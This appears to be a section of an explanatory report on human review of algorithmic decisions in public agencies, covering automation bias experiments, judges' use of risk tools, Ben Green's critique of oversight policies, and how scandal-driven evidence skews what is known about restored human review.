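The hypothetical agency in the first section makes 100,000 decisions a month, and its reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see. The table shows how many correct results the reviewers could wrongly change before review did more harm than good.

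| Cases sent to a person | Errors by the tool | Errors corrected | Break-even share of correct results wrongly changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 most doubtful | 800 | 560 | 13% |
| Next 15,000 | 1,200 | 840 | 6% |
| Remaining 80,000 | 800 | 560 | 0.7% |

A reviewer who wrongly changed 3% of correct results would correct many more errors than they created in the first two groups, but in the last group would create over 2,000 errors while correcting 560. Sending every case to a person can therefore make decisions worse. This calculation counts all errors equally, so checking only accusations could still be worthwhile even if reviewers made mistakes more often.

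Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to find out when people follow advice. They looked for automation bias, a tendency to trust a computer too readily, and selective adherence, a tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype.

In the first experiment, 605 participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Those told it came from an algorithm did not follow it more than the others did. The second experiment, with 904 participants, confirmed this and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and the source of the prediction made no significant difference.

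Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. They again found no automation bias, but this time no selective adherence either. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination, although the civil servants may already have differed from the earlier participants before the scandal. If the scandal did raise awareness, that awareness is a safeguard that could fade, and only repeating the experiment years later would show whether it has.

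In the experiment reported in *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers trusted and followed a mock predictive policing system's recommendations when these agreed with their own intuition. Explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Such officers may correct a faulty system when they disagree with it, but they are less likely to catch an error they share, and a fair system will do little to correct their own biases.

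Research shows that judges often depart from algorithmic advice, with mixed results. According to *Man and machine* (2026), judges in one trial followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. A study of sentencing found that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would deviate from the algorithm, and that black defendants received longer sentences. But a 2025 study found that some judges outperformed the algorithm. Adding facts from the case reports, such as homelessness or aggravating circumstances, improved a model's predictions of these judges' decisions but worsened its predictions for judges who did less well than the algorithm. The better judges were apparently using relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

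The evidence from child protection is more encouraging for review bands, which are supposed to let people and algorithms correct some of each other's errors. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment with staff who decide which families to investigate. An algorithm helped workers reduce their tendency to investigate Black children, especially those it scored as low risk. The workers prevented some of the extra investigations of Hispanic and low-income families that the algorithm would have caused by itself.

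Very few studies measure whether such behaviour lasts. One exception is Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of judges in Kentucky. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that the judges adjusted their decisions to a risk tool and then drifted back to their earlier habits. The tool lost influence, which is the reverse of the usual worry about automation, but the case still suggests that a formal change in who decides, or on what advice, may alter practice for only a short time.

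### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, doubts that requiring human oversight protects people at all. In a 2022 article, he examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He also argued that the policies legitimize faulty systems, because a government can point to the person who will check an algorithm to justify adopting one it could not otherwise defend. That person can then be blamed when something goes wrong, despite having had little power to correct the system.

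Green's argument draws partly on experiments he ran with Yiling Chen. Two recent works summarize their 2019 results differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that a risk score did not improve participants' accuracy and in some conditions widened racial disparities. *Man and machine* reports that people who received recommendations predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. Green and Chen published more than one experiment that year, so the two works may be describing different ones. In both summaries, participants were a poor safeguard against the algorithm's errors.

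The later research makes Green's claim about people's abilities look too general. Child protection workers corrected some of the algorithm's disparities, some judges outperformed a risk tool, and Michigan's fraud findings were wrong about half as often when an investigator took part. These results do not refute his argument about legitimacy. Michigan's investigators were still often wrong, and their involvement could have made the findings look more trustworthy than they were.

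Green instead proposes requiring evidence before an agency starts using a system. The agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show that the proposed form of oversight works, and the public could review and reject its case. This would have caught the aged care tool, whose final version nobody had trialled. It would help less with a system that passes at first and then loses its reviewers over the years, unless the agency had to repeat the process.

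*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight mainly as an organizational problem. It recommends giving reviewers information and authority, as Britain's data protection regulator also does, and training them on cases where the system is known to be wrong. It also says that overriding the system should not damage reviewers' careers, for instance by lowering their score on a productivity target. An agency could break this last condition by raising its monthly target, even if its rules on human review stayed the same.

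Green's objection also makes it harder to judge whether a reversal succeeded. If an agency restores only nominal review, keeping it for twenty years is not a success, and may even prolong the use of a bad system by making it easier to defend.

### The cases nobody records

Most of what is known about reversals comes from scandals, which are an unrepresentative sample. In a hypothetical example, 200 organizations restore human review after harm, and half of them later drop it. Outsiders hear about 30% of those that drop it, because some of them fail again, but only 10% of those that keep it. Of the 40 cases outsiders know about, 30 would have dropped the review, so the rate would appear to be 75% instead of the true 50%.

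Selection can also bias the evidence in the opposite direction. Robodebt led to a court ruling and a royal commission, which make it harder to bring income averaging back. A bank that restored a human check after a few hundred complaints would have no such constraints and could drop it again without anyone outside noticing. If most known cases are backed by laws and courts, they will make reversals look more durable than they usually are.

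The surveys have the same problem. Redden and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete and that patterns are hard to establish without public registers of automated systems. Johnson and colleagues chose campaigns with enough published information to reconstruct a timeline, so their count of 24 abandoned systems out of 40 is not a success rate. The study of drug companies avoided this problem by starting with every company in a defined group. To do the same for automated decisions, researchers would need a list of every agency or firm that uses them, including those that never had a scandal.

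Public registers would supply part of that list, but they usually describe how a system is supposed to work. An entry may show that a person can change the result, but not how many cases that person sees. To detect a gradual narrowing of human review, outsiders would need yearly figures on it, including some from before the scandal. An agency may never have collected those figures.

Few agencies publish even the share of decisions that people review. The Dutch benefits agency published a count of the calculations its staff handled in 2025, but one year's count cannot show a trend or how many results the staff changed.
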